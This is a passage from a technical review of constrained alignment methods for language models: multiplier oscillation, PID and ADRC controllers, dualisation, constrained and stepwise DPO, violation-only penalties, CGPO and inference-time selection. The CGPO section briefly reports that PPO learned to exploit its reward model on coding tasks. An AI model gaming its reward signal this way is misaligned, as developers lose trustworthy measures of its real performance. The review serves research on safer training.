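*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) attributes the high harmlessness in the first row to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in language models. But this correlation doesn't explain why Safe RLHF achieved a higher reward than plain PPO, which optimised only for reward. Adding a constraint can't raise the maximum reward a policy can reach. If all the runs used the same reward model and KL penalty, plain PPO must have stopped well short of its best policy, so the table probably overstates the benefit of the constraint.

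*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* reports a similarly puzzling result from rerunning Safe RLHF on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The paper's own method is stricter, requiring average harm plus a margin for uncertainty to stay below the threshold. Yet when both methods' answers were safe, the stricter method's answer earned the higher reward 70.2% of the time with a Llama model and 92.2% with a Qwen model. The two methods used different policy-gradient algorithms, which may explain part of the gap. The rerun also isn't a faithful replication of Safe RLHF, because its cost model learned only from comparisons, without the safe-or-unsafe labels that make 0 a meaningful threshold.

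The starting model can change the ranking too. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) again used GPT-4 as the judge. With Alpaca-7B, the paper's method beat Safe RLHF in 63% of comparisons and lost in 18%. With a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each method won 42%.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that read images and compares constrained training with training on one quality at a time. On the paper's own test set, a model trained only for safety scored 0.957 on safety, where 0.5 means no better than the starting model. The constrained version scored 0.579 on safety and 0.770 on helpfulness. This shows that using both scores gives a more balanced model than using one, but a weighted sum also uses both, so the comparison doesn't show whether constrained training is better than a weighted sum.

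### Why the multiplier overshoots

Under the ordinary rule, λ is its starting value plus α times the sum of all past violations. λ keeps rising while average harm is above the threshold, even after it is large enough to bring harm down. By the time harm reaches the threshold, λ is too high. Harm then keeps falling until enough negative violations have accumulated to cancel the earlier positive ones.

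A small model shows the cycle. Suppose the right value of the multiplier λ is 1, and the policy starts exactly at the threshold with no penalty (λ = 0). At each update, average harm rises by $0.1\times(1-\lambda)$, and λ then rises by 0.1 times the violation.

| Update | Violation | λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Harm rises because there is no penalty |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | λ is right but keeps rising, because harm is above the threshold |
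| 31 | 0 | 2 | Harm is right but keeps falling, because λ is too high |
| 47 | −1 | 1 | λ is right again but keeps falling |
| 63 | 0 | 0 | The cycle starts again |

During training, average harm and λ both oscillate, with λ peaking a quarter of a cycle after harm. Stooke and colleagues found this pattern in their robot experiments. With a language model, the helpfulness score would probably rise and fall too, as the policy swings between being too permissive and too cautious.

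The policies at updates 16 and 47 differ by 2 points of harm, although the average violation over a full cycle is zero. A developer who looks only at the average for the whole run might miss this difference and think the method has worked. Developers usually release the last policy, so the result depends on where in the cycle training stops. Li and colleagues give this as a reason for their "optimistic" updates, which change the loop with the aim of making the last policy settle.

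The waves can die out. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis that treats the policy and the multiplier like a weight on a spring, with the curvature of the objective and the constraint acting as friction. The small model above has no curvature and so no friction. A KL penalty adds curvature, at least for a policy that can represent any distribution, and a stronger penalty adds more. A coefficient as low as the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used may add very little.

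GRPO can add instability of its own if the method combines the scores before normalising them. Suppose a reward and two costs each vary by one standard deviation within a group of answers, independently of each other, and both multipliers are 1. The combined score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}$, so each cost enters the update with a weight of 0.58. If the first multiplier rises to 3, the standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{11}$ and the weight on the second cost drops to 0.30, although its multiplier hasn't changed. The second constraint may then start to fail, so its multiplier has to rise too. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by standardising each advantage separately, as GDPO does, and reports that this makes the multipliers steadier.

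### PID control

Engineers have dealt with this kind of overshoot for a long time, in thermostats and cruise controls for example. A controller that reacts only to the sum of past errors is called an integral controller, and the ordinary multiplier rule is one. The standard improvement is a PID controller, which adds a term proportional to the current error and one based on its rate of change (the derivative). Stooke and colleagues applied it to λ:

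$$\lambda = \big[K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big]_+$$

Here Δ is the current violation, $I$ is the running sum of violations and ∂ is the rise in average harm since the last update. The brackets replace negative values with zero, and the method does the same to $I$ and ∂. With $K_P=K_D=0$ the formula reduces to an integral controller.

The proportional term raises λ while harm is above the threshold and disappears as soon as harm returns to it, so it leaves no excess in λ afterwards. In the small model, adding this term with $K_P=1$ reduces the peak violation from 1 to 0.55 and the peak of λ from 2 to about 1.3. Harm then dips less than 0.1 below the threshold, and the oscillations soon die out.

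The derivative term can act before any violation occurs. Suppose the threshold is 0, average harm rises from −1 to −0.5, and the running sum is zero. With $K_P=1$ and $K_D=2$, the multiplier is $-0.5 + 2\times0.5 = 0.5$, so training already penalises harm. Because the method ignores falls in harm, the term never slows an improvement.

Stooke and colleagues tested the formula in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary rule overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. In a task with a four-legged robot, adding the proportional term reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise across a wide range of values for $K_I$. In another task, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot. The controller also made $K_I$ easier to choose, because a developer could vary it by several orders of magnitude and still get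 good results.

Other researchers have found PID control more sensitive to its settings. *LOCU* (2026) tested it on a task with several constraints and found fairly stable behaviour only in a narrow range of settings, such as $K_I=0.001$. The constraints all act on the same policy, so a correction for one can disturb the others. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the extra terms also add settings to tune.

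PID control may not help much when the costs keep changing. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) varied the cost slowly, at a frequency that amplified the multiplier's own oscillations. PID control removed the amplified oscillation but not the direct effect of the changing cost, and it recovered only a fifth to a quarter of what the ordinary method had lost.

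There is less evidence from language models. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trained a customer-service agent that could offer vouchers and used a PID-controlled penalty to limit how often it did so. With a limit of 30%, the voucher rate settled fairly smoothly. With a limit of 20%, the penalty brought the rate down in the first 40 steps, but the agent then started to exceed the limit again and the penalty spiked a second time around step 70.

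### Slower updates and upper limits

A developer can also try a smaller learning rate for λ, so that the policy has time to respond before λ moves again. Stooke and colleagues note that earlier convergence proofs relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy. But a slower multiplier also lets the policy break the constraint for many updates. In the small model, cutting the multiplier's learning rate to a quarter doubles both the peak violation and the length of the cycle.

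Stooke and colleagues also found that raising λ's learning rate made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they vanished. At the highest rates, however, λ jumped between extremes in response to noise, and the robots earned less reward. Slower updates mainly help when the policy settles quickly after each change in λ, because the measured harm then reflects the current penalty. If pursuing reward keeps increasing harm in the meantime, updating λ slowly makes the overshoot worse.

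*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that computing the best λ after each policy update, instead of adjusting it in small steps, would make it jump between zero and its maximum, even if harm were measured perfectly. With the policy held fixed, the quantity that λ should minimise is λ times the amount by which average harm is below the threshold. The best λ is therefore as large as the method allows if average harm is even slightly above the threshold, and zero if it is slightly below. The paper adds a quadratic term, which makes the best λ rise gradually with the violation.

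Another common safeguard is an upper limit on λ. *Safe RLHF-V* reports that ordinary updates could make image-reading models collapse, so it keeps λ between zero and a maximum. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* also restricts λ to a bounded range when it applies Safe RLHF's objective to a language model with only 70 million parameters. The paper proves that the problem with bounded λ is equivalent to the constrained problem if the range includes a correct multiplier and some policy keeps average harm strictly below the threshold.

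A developer doesn't know the correct multiplier in advance, so the maximum set for it could be too low. In the three-answer example, a threshold of −0.9 needs a multiplier of about 3.2. With a maximum of 2, λ would rise to 2 and stay there, and average harm would settle at −0.70, which misses the threshold. The constrained method would then be a weighted sum with a weight of 2. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) states the condition for language-model agents with spending budgets. Once training has settled, a positive multiplier guarantees that the agent overspends at exactly the permitted rate only if the multiplier is below its maximum.

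Choosing the multiplier's maximum can require the sort of search over hand-set weights that constrained optimisation is meant to avoid. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of its simulated maze and robot environments. It set the maximum at the largest value up to which the agent kept more than 75% of its unpenalised return, which ranged from 1 to 30 depending on the environment. In training, the average multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of its maximum, so the limits were loose enough.

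### The disturbance-rejecting controller

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a more elaborate design called active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC treats everything that changes average harm, such as noise and shifts in the policy, as a single disturbance. It estimates this disturbance from recent harm scores and sets λ to cancel it.

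ADRC also changes the target. At the start of training, average harm is often far above the threshold, and a controller that tries to close the whole gap at once is likely to overshoot. Zhang and colleagues replace the fixed threshold $b$ with a moving one that begins at the current level of harm $h_0$ and gradually tightens. If harm is steady at the start, the moving threshold after $t$ updates is

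$$r(t) = b + (h_0-b)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

where $c_r$ sets the speed. With a starting harm of 2, a threshold of 0 and $c_r=0.1$, the limit is 1.47 after 10 updates, 0.40 after 30 and 0.08 after 50.

Writing $h$ for average harm, a dot for a rate of change and two dots for the rate at which that changes, the update is

$$\lambda = K_P\,(h-r) + K_I\!\int (h-r)\,dt + K_D\,(\dot h-\dot r) - \ddot r$$

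This method is a PID controller with a moving threshold. It also differs from ordinary PID control in how the developer sets the three gains, which all depend on two tuning constants, $k_p$ and $k_d$, and on the speed ω at which the method estimates the disturbance: $K_P=k_p+\omega k_d$, $K_I=\omega k_p$ and $K_D=k_d+\omega$. The method calculates a safe lower bound for ω from the costs observed during training.

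In simulated robot tasks, training with the new controller, ADRC, spent less time above the cost limit. With PPO on a racing-car task, the violation rate was 80.9% with the ordinary rule, 72.3% with PID control and 47.1% with ADRC. The advantage was much smaller with TD3, another training algorithm, where the rates were 75.3%, 73.3% and 71.2%. Much of the benefit seems to come from the moving threshold, since removing it in a separate test on the same task raised ADRC's violation rate from 33.1% to 65.4%.

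The results of Zhang and colleagues' method varied a lot with its settings. Violations ranged from 33.1% to 62.8% as they changed $c_r$ from 0.05 to 0.25, and from 20.4% to 70.0% as they changed $k_p$ from 0.01 to 1. They describe the method as robust to these settings because every value they tried beat PID control, but a developer who chose badly would lose most of the improvement.

These figures also measure violations during training, which matter less for language models. A robot that breaks a limit during training can damage itself or its surroundings, but a language model's training answers normally reach no users, so a developer can tolerate many violations if the final policy is good. Zhang and colleagues' test of trained policies in a simulated swimming task is therefore more relevant. With PPO, ADRC had an average cost of 16.8 and violated the limit 14.2% of the time, while PID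 control had an average cost of 22.4 and violated it 28.0% of the time. ADRC earned slightly less reward (29.4 against 30.1). With another algorithm, TRPO, ADRC was safer and also earned more reward than PID control.

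## Methods that avoid continuous adjustment

A multiplier that changes throughout training can overshoot, and the developer has to tune its starting value and learning rate. Several groups have therefore tried to avoid adjusting it continuously. Some compute the multiplier before training, or update it only between complete training runs. Others state a threshold in their theory but set the weight by hand in practice. A third approach changes the penalty so that it applies only when a constraint is violated, and a fourth keeps the model frozen and selects among its answers.

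### Finding the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues minimise the dual function before training, using only answers from the reference model. Their one-shot method has four steps:

1. The reference model writes many answers to each prompt in a sample, and the reward and safety models score them.
2. For a trial value of λ, the method reweights the answers with the exact formula and calculates how safe the resulting policy would be on average.
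3. It adjusts λ until that average matches the required safety margin.
4. The developer trains the policy once on the merged reward, with λ fixed.

The researchers generated and scored 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, 128,000 answers in total. The search for λ then needs only arithmetic on the stored scores. A developer can reuse those scores to find λ for another margin or KL coefficient.

For the training step, Huang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. DPO relies on the same exact formula. If a policy is optimal for some reward under a KL penalty, the reward gap between two answers equals β times the gap in their values of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss:

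$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_+$ is the preferred answer and $y_-$ the other one. In the one-shot method, the merged reward decides which answer counts as preferred.

Huang and colleagues trained a model at each of eight multipliers and compared its average safety gain with the prediction.

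| λ | Predicted gain | Measured gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

The prediction lies within the interval in six cases, and in the other two the model was safer than predicted. The table also shows that the effect of raising λ depends on its starting value. Raising it from 0.10 to 0.50 adds 2.6 points of predicted safety, while raising it from 1.25 to 2.00 adds less than one.

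The number of answers per prompt matters more than the number of prompts. With β at 0.1, an answer whose merged reward is one point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight ($e^{10}$), so the estimate for a prompt often depends mainly on its one or two highest-scoring answers. If a small sample contains no very safe answer, the search returns a larger λ to reach the margin. Huang and colleagues saw this bias with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, mainly at strict margins, whereas about 600 prompts were enough. The prediction therefore describes the best reweighting of 128 answers, while the ideal policy could also favour high-scoring answers too rare to appear in such a sample.

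A second version of the method needs no reward or safety model. The developer trains one policy on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons, then derives scores from how far each policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. This version performed slightly worse than the first, partly because the derived scores were less well calibrated than the reward models' scores.

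One-shot dualisation removes the need to choose a starting value and learning rate for λ, and it can't oscillate. It still has a threshold, in the form of a safety margin. GPT-4 Turbo judged the models trained with the first version to be safer than the alternatives, including the first-round Safe RLHF model, at any given level of helpfulness. But the experiments covered only one constraint and one 7-billion-parameter model.

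### Updating the multiplier between training runs

The one-shot method has no step for correcting a policy that misses its target. Suppose a network trained at the calculated multiplier falls short of the ideal policy, with average harm of 0.2 instead of 0. A developer could measure this, raise λ and train again.

Iterative dualisation repeats this cycle. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025) develops it as an extension of the one-shot method. Its analysis centres on the gap that arises because a network with a fixed set of parameters cannot represent every policy, according to Du, Kong and Srikant's *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). The optimality result holds only up to that gap, so repeating the cycle corrects the multiplier but does not expand the set of policies the network can represent.

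Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, had already combined the same alternation with DPO. Their method, constrained DPO, relabels every training pair with the merged reward $r-\lambda c$ and trains the policy on the new labels. The trained policy then generates four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a cost model scores them. The method then updates λ by the ordinary rule, with a learning rate of 0.04. This cycle repeats for up to 15 rounds. Among the resulting models that meet the limit, the method returns the one with the highest reward.

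This method also has a threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 0. They started from a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and an initial λ of 0.5, and λ settled near 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

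The last model comes closest to the limit without exceeding it. Its advantage over Safe RLHF is harder to interpret, because the Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B and ended far below the limit, giving up more reward than the constraint required.

The two constrained models also don't fit the theory well. At λ = 0.4, training should maximise $r-0.4c$ minus the KL penalty. The model trained this way scores 4.49 on $r-0.4c$, while the model trained at λ = 1 scores 6.69. With β at 0.1, the KL penalty could explain this only if the λ = 1 model had moved at least 22 units of KL divergence further from the reference model. Otherwise, training at λ = 0.4 did not find the best policy for its objective.

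One reason may be how the pairs were labelled. In theory, the method should pick each pair's winner at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, but Liu and colleagues always chose the higher-scoring answer to save computation. A lead of 0.1 points therefore produced the same label as a lead of 10. The loop has an advantage over calculating λ in advance because it can still find a λ at which this training procedure meets the limit, even if that λ differs from the theoretical value.

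Huang and colleagues point out that the update rule doesn't stop λ at zero. If a policy stayed well within the limit, λ could turn negative and training would start to reward harm.

Each constrained model can also take up to 15 rounds of training, which is a lot. DPO needs little enough compute that Liu and colleagues could run everything on one 40-gigabyte graphics processor, but a developer who can run 15 rounds could instead train at 15 fixed weights and keep the best policy that meets the limit. The loop's advantage is that it concentrates its attempts near the right weight.

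### Training on preference pairs in steps

Constrained DPO still needs a reward model and a cost model to relabel the pairs. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, avoid both by training for one quality at a time. Their method uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r-\lambda c}{\beta}\right) = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda c}{\beta}\right)$$

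A developer can therefore train the policy for helpfulness first, then train the resulting model for safety, using it as the new reference model with a KL coefficient of β/λ. In the three-answer example, the first step gives probabilities of 9% for the refusal, 24% for the cautious answer and 67% for the full answer. The second step, with λ at 0.898, multiplies these by 2.46, 1 and 0.17. After rescaling, they are 38%, 42% and 19%, the same as when both scores are optimised together.

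Each step can use its own prompts and its own training algorithm. The researchers tried DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers marked as good or bad. KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety worked well, but DPO for helpfulness followed by KTO for safety did much worse. The order of the two qualities sometimes affected the results, most noticeably at a β/λ of 0.01, although in theory it shouldn't.

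The theory includes a threshold, but Wachi and colleagues say that how to find λ is unresolved. They considered repeated updates too slow and too sensitive to noisy measurements of the policy, so they tested a wide range of values of β/λ, which in practice replaces the threshold with a hand-set weight.

A variant that takes less compute replaces the sweep with merging. The developer trains one safety model with a multiplier, $\bar\lambda$, chosen to be large, and then averages its parameters with those of the helpfulness model, giving the safety model a share $q$. In theory, this should give sensible results because it approximates averaging the two models' log-probabilities for whole answers and rescaling them, which would produce exactly the best policy for a multiplier of $q\bar\lambda$. Wachi and colleagues tried shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so $q$ is also a hand-set weight, but changing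 it requires no further training.

Safe RLHF's evaluation used the same hostile prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, which tends to make safe models look helpful. Wachi and colleagues instead judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 hostile ones. With GPT-4 as the judge, several of their models beat the Safe RLHF models on both measures.

Du and colleagues' primal-dual DPO also starts with a policy trained on helpfulness comparisons. It then trains on harm comparisons, using a loss that replaces the reward model with the first policy's probabilities. In the theoretical version, the threshold is 0 and λ changes after each complete training run. To measure harm, the developer asks people several times whether each sampled answer is safe. If 27% of the replies are "unsafe", the answer gets a cost of about −1, because $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27. The method returns one of its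 trained policies at random.

Such repeated labelling is expensive, so Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. The main one fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4 by hand. The other starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and updates λ using an existing cost model. This second version took less than an hour of extra training and improved the results considerably. A developer who wants to restore the threshold therefore needs a cost model, although someone else may already have trained one.

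The loss in the fixed version is the same as Wachi and colleagues' loss for a DPO safety step after a DPO helpfulness step. Writing $\pi_r$ for the helpfulness policy, $y_s$ for the safer answer and $y_h$ for the more harmful one, both reduce to

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_h\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

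because the original reference model cancels out. Du and colleagues report better results than the stepwise method without merging, but the loss can't be the reason. The starting point of the second step, the choice of λ or other training settings must account for the difference. They also criticise the stepwise method for requiring prior knowledge of the best multiplier, and their own fixed version has the same weakness.

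On the Safe RLHF project's test prompts, the models with λ set to 2, 3 and 4 did about as well as the merged stepwise model. None of them matched the third-round Safe RLHF model, which needs separate reward and cost models and much more memory to train.

SafeDPO (2025) reduces the procedure to a single DPO run. Du and colleagues describe its central step as swapping the labels in any pair where the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe. The developer doesn't have to find a multiplier or set a limit on average harm. The annotators' safe-or-unsafe labels set the boundary, and the safe answer is preferred in every mixed pair, however slight the violation or large the loss of helpfulness. A developer who wants a limit of −3 instead of 0 can't express it through the swap. Du and colleagues found that SafeDPO did clearly worse than their method, which they attribute to inefficient learning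 about costs.

### Penalising only violations

Pandit and colleagues keep the threshold $d$ but replace the multiplier with a fixed penalty that is zero while average harm is within the limit:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[c]-d,\,0\big)$$

Unlike a weighted sum, this objective gives no extra reward for reducing harm below the limit, so a developer can choose a large λ without making the best policy extremely cautious. In the three-answer example with a limit of 0, any λ above 0.898 gives a best policy with average harm of exactly 0. A smaller λ leaves the same violation as it would in a weighted sum.

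The method, Certifiable Safe RLHF, takes its name from a bound on the violation. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ and

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\varepsilon},$$

the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof compares two policies. One that meets the limit pays no penalty, so it scores at least 0, provided that rewards are never negative. One that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores less than $R_{\max}-\lambda\varepsilon$, which is at most 0, so it can't be the best.

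Reward models trained on comparisons often give negative scores, and the paper allows rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$. With that range, the same argument requires a weight twice as large. The bound can also be far higher than necessary. In the three-answer example, the maximum reward is 2, so keeping the violation below 0.1 would require a weight of 20, although 0.898 is enough to remove it. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the limit applies to an average, so the certificate doesn't cover individual answers.

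In their experiments, the researchers tried several values of λ instead of using the bound to set it, and they say the right choice depends on the task. With λ fixed at 30, all the plotted answers were on the safe side of the boundary, but many became much less helpful, including borderline answers that were already safe.

That loss is understandable, even though the best policy shouldn't change once λ is large enough. Training measures average cost on a batch of answers, so noise can switch the penalty on. The update then pushes cost down with a weight of 30, which also makes answers with acceptable but above-average costs less likely. The next batch may switch the penalty off again. A developer therefore has to find, by trial and error, a weight large enough to enforce the limit but small enough for stable training.

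Pandit and colleagues compared their method with Safe RLHF on 120 jailbreak prompts that weren't used in training. Their method gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22, but the judge was the same cost model they had trained their policy against. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, the new method's win rate against Safe RLHF was 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. The two methods also used different cost models, and Pandit and colleagues leave separating the effects of the penalty and the cost model to future work.

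### Judging each answer during training

Meta's constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO), introduced in *The Perfect Blend* (2024), applies its constraints to individual answers rather than to an average. A set of judges checks each answer the policy samples. Some judges are programs, which compare a maths result with the known solution or run tests on code. Others are language models that look for problems such as false claims or needless refusals. Training then favours answers that pass the checks and score well on the reward model, and discourages those that fail.

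CGPO gives each kind of task its own reward model, judges and training settings, so the developer doesn't have to find one set of weights that suits chat, maths and code. The paper reports that CGPO improved on PPO by 7.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, and by 12.5% on Arena-Hard, which has harder questions. PPO learned to exploit its reward model on coding tasks, but CGPO did not.

CGPO has no multiplier. Its pass-or-fail checks, like the safety cut-off in Llama 2, prevent a high reward from cancelling a violation. The developer instead makes choices when writing the judges' instructions, such as how cautious an answer can be before a judge calls it a needless refusal.

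### Leaving the model frozen

A developer can also apply a constraint without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring rule picks one. Pandit and colleagues tested this with ten answers and the score $r-\lambda\max(c-d,0)$. Because the penalty applies to each answer, it limits how far the chosen answer can exceed the limit $d$. The excess is at most ε if rewards are non-negative, at least one of the ten answers is within the limit, and λ is at least $R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. They report that over 90% of the selected answers were safe, compared with 60% for Safe RLHF.

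*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* introduces LARA, which calculates the weight λ so that the developer doesn't have to choose it. LARA finds λ from sampled answers to a small set of calibration prompts, then uses $r-\lambda c$ to select answers. This follows the first half of one-shot dualisation but skips the training run. The developer still sets a threshold, and changing it only requires repeating the search for λ. However, the developer has to generate and score N answers for every user request.

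The calculated λ is exact for the policy in the formula, but not for best-of-N, although the paper describes it as exact for methods that sample whole answers. The policy sometimes gives lower-scoring answers, whereas best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the three-answer example with λ at 0.898, the merged scores are 0.90 for the refusal, 1.00 for the cautious answer and 0.20 for the full one. Picking the best of four gives the cautious answer 80% of the time, the refusal 19% and the full answer 1%. Average harm is then −0.16 instead of 0, and would differ for another N.

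The mismatch seems to have been small in the paper's tests. With two models of about 3 billion parameters and one of 8 billion, the calculated weight met the limit. For the two smaller models, lower weights violated the limit and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

LARA can also guide a model token by token, raising the probability of next tokens that lead to better scores. Exact guidance would require averaging over every possible continuation, which is infeasible, so the calculated λ is only a rule of thumb here. In the paper's main model-scored comparison, all three token-level methods made a Llama model less helpful than it was without guidance. Two of them scored unfinished answers inaccurately. One used a reward model trained only on complete answers, and the other assumed that every fragment of a preferred answer was itself preferable. The third method, which learned to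 predict the final score from a fragment, did best of the three.

The same comparison, on 1,024 prompts, included trained models. Best-of-N with the calculated weight of 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, while Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall. When GPT-4o mini was the judge, however, best-of-N's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings changed little across weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.

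The paper attributes this result to the judge, GPT-4o mini. Its ratings for the two qualities had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models, so it may have rated general quality both times. Alternatively, the weight may have mostly changed features that only these scoring models detect. The group behind Safe RLHF made both BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's reward and cost models, and the models that scored the results. Human ratings of harmlessness at the three weights would help decide between the two explanations.

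## How much tuning remains

A developer who replaces a hand-set weight with a constraint no longer has to guess the weight, but must choose a threshold, a starting multiplier, a learning rate for the multiplier, and often an upper bound or controller gains. Whether this saves work depends mostly on which settings can be reused on the next project.

### Counting the settings

The table counts the tuning choices for a model trained on helpfulness plus one or four extra scores. "Shared" means all four constraints use the same settings, such as the starting multiplier and learning rate, and "separate" means each has its own. The count leaves out the KL coefficient and the policy's learning rate because most of these approaches need both.

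| Approach | Needed for each extra score | Other settings | One extra score | Four, shared | Four, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | weight | normalisation rule | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ordinary multiplier rule | threshold | starting multiplier, learning rate, upper bound | 4 | 7 | 16 |
| PID control | threshold | starting multiplier, upper bound, three gains | 6 | 9 | 24 |
| One-shot dualisation | threshold | number of prompts, answers per prompt | 3 | 6 | 6 |
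| Penalty on violations only | threshold | penalty weight | 2 | 5 | 8 |

Constrained methods that use GRPO also need a normalisation rule, which adds one to their totals.

The weighted sum has few settings, but it can need the most training runs. A full grid of four weights with five values each takes 625. With constrained optimisation, a developer who already knows the four acceptable limits doesn't have to search for thresholds, and one run could be enough if the other settings work at their default values.

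In a system that combines both approaches, like that of Li and colleagues, each constraint replaces only one fixed weight. *What to Edit Next* (2026) describes a model that suggests follow-up edits to people editing images in a chat. Its training combines five rewards and adjusts only the weights on length and diversity. Each of these weights rises when the model misses the corresponding target and falls when the model meets it. The developers had to choose nine numbers: five starting weights, two targets, an update rate and a cut-off for too little diversity. A fixed weighted sum would need only the five weights.

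### Values and mechanics

A threshold sets how much harm is acceptable, and people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about it. The multiplier's learning rate is a technical choice. If training ran to convergence, any workable learning rate would lead to the same policy, but a different threshold would generally lead to a different one. A safety team could therefore set the threshold and leave the learning rate to engineers.

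The right value for a hand-set weight depends both on how much harm is acceptable and on the units of the reward models. Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, question what an instruction such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would imply.

In a run of limited length, however, the learning rate for λ can also change the trade-off. In the earlier example of the refusal, the cautious answer and the full answer, suppose the threshold is 0, λ starts at 0, and the policy adapts fully after each of 300 updates. With a learning rate of 0.01, average harm ends below 0.03. With a learning rate of 0.001, λ reaches only 0.31 and average harm ends at 0.82, so the developer gets the policy that belongs to a threshold of 0.82.

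The *Lagrangian Methods* page in the documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that developers often have to set the starting multiplier and its learning rate by hand. If either is too large, the reward may suffer, and with smaller values the policy may break its limits. The page says developers often struggle to find a compromise, which is also the usual complaint about hand-set weights.

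In some methods, the developer doesn't set the threshold directly. Agnihotri and colleagues say that the right thresholds are unknown in practice, so their method sets each one to a fraction of what an earlier version of the policy achieved and updates it at regular intervals. The developer chooses the fraction and the interval. In their tests, the method stayed effective under poor choices of both, but the threshold no longer reflects what anyone considers acceptable. For example, if the fraction is 0.9 and people prefer the policy's answers on safety 60% of the time, the next threshold is 54%. If the policy drops to that level, the following threshold is about 49%.

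### Eight robot tasks and 2,480 runs

In a study released in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues compared fixed and automatic multipliers on eight simulated tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. In the four navigation tasks, a robot moves around a plane, for example to reach a goal or push an object, and contact with certain objects or areas adds to its cost. In the four velocity tasks, a jointed robot must move forward as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit.

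On each of eight tasks, one study trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. It used the results to pick the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits, then compared these with multipliers updated by the ordinary gradient rule and by PID control. With ten random seeds per setting, this took 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs and about 57,000 CPU core-hours.

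Each cell below gives the average return (total reward) and then the average cost over the last 5% of training. A dagger marks an average cost above the limit.

| Task | Cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Gradient rule | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5† |
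| Goal | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5† | 22.8 / 25.5† | 24.7 / 30.8† |
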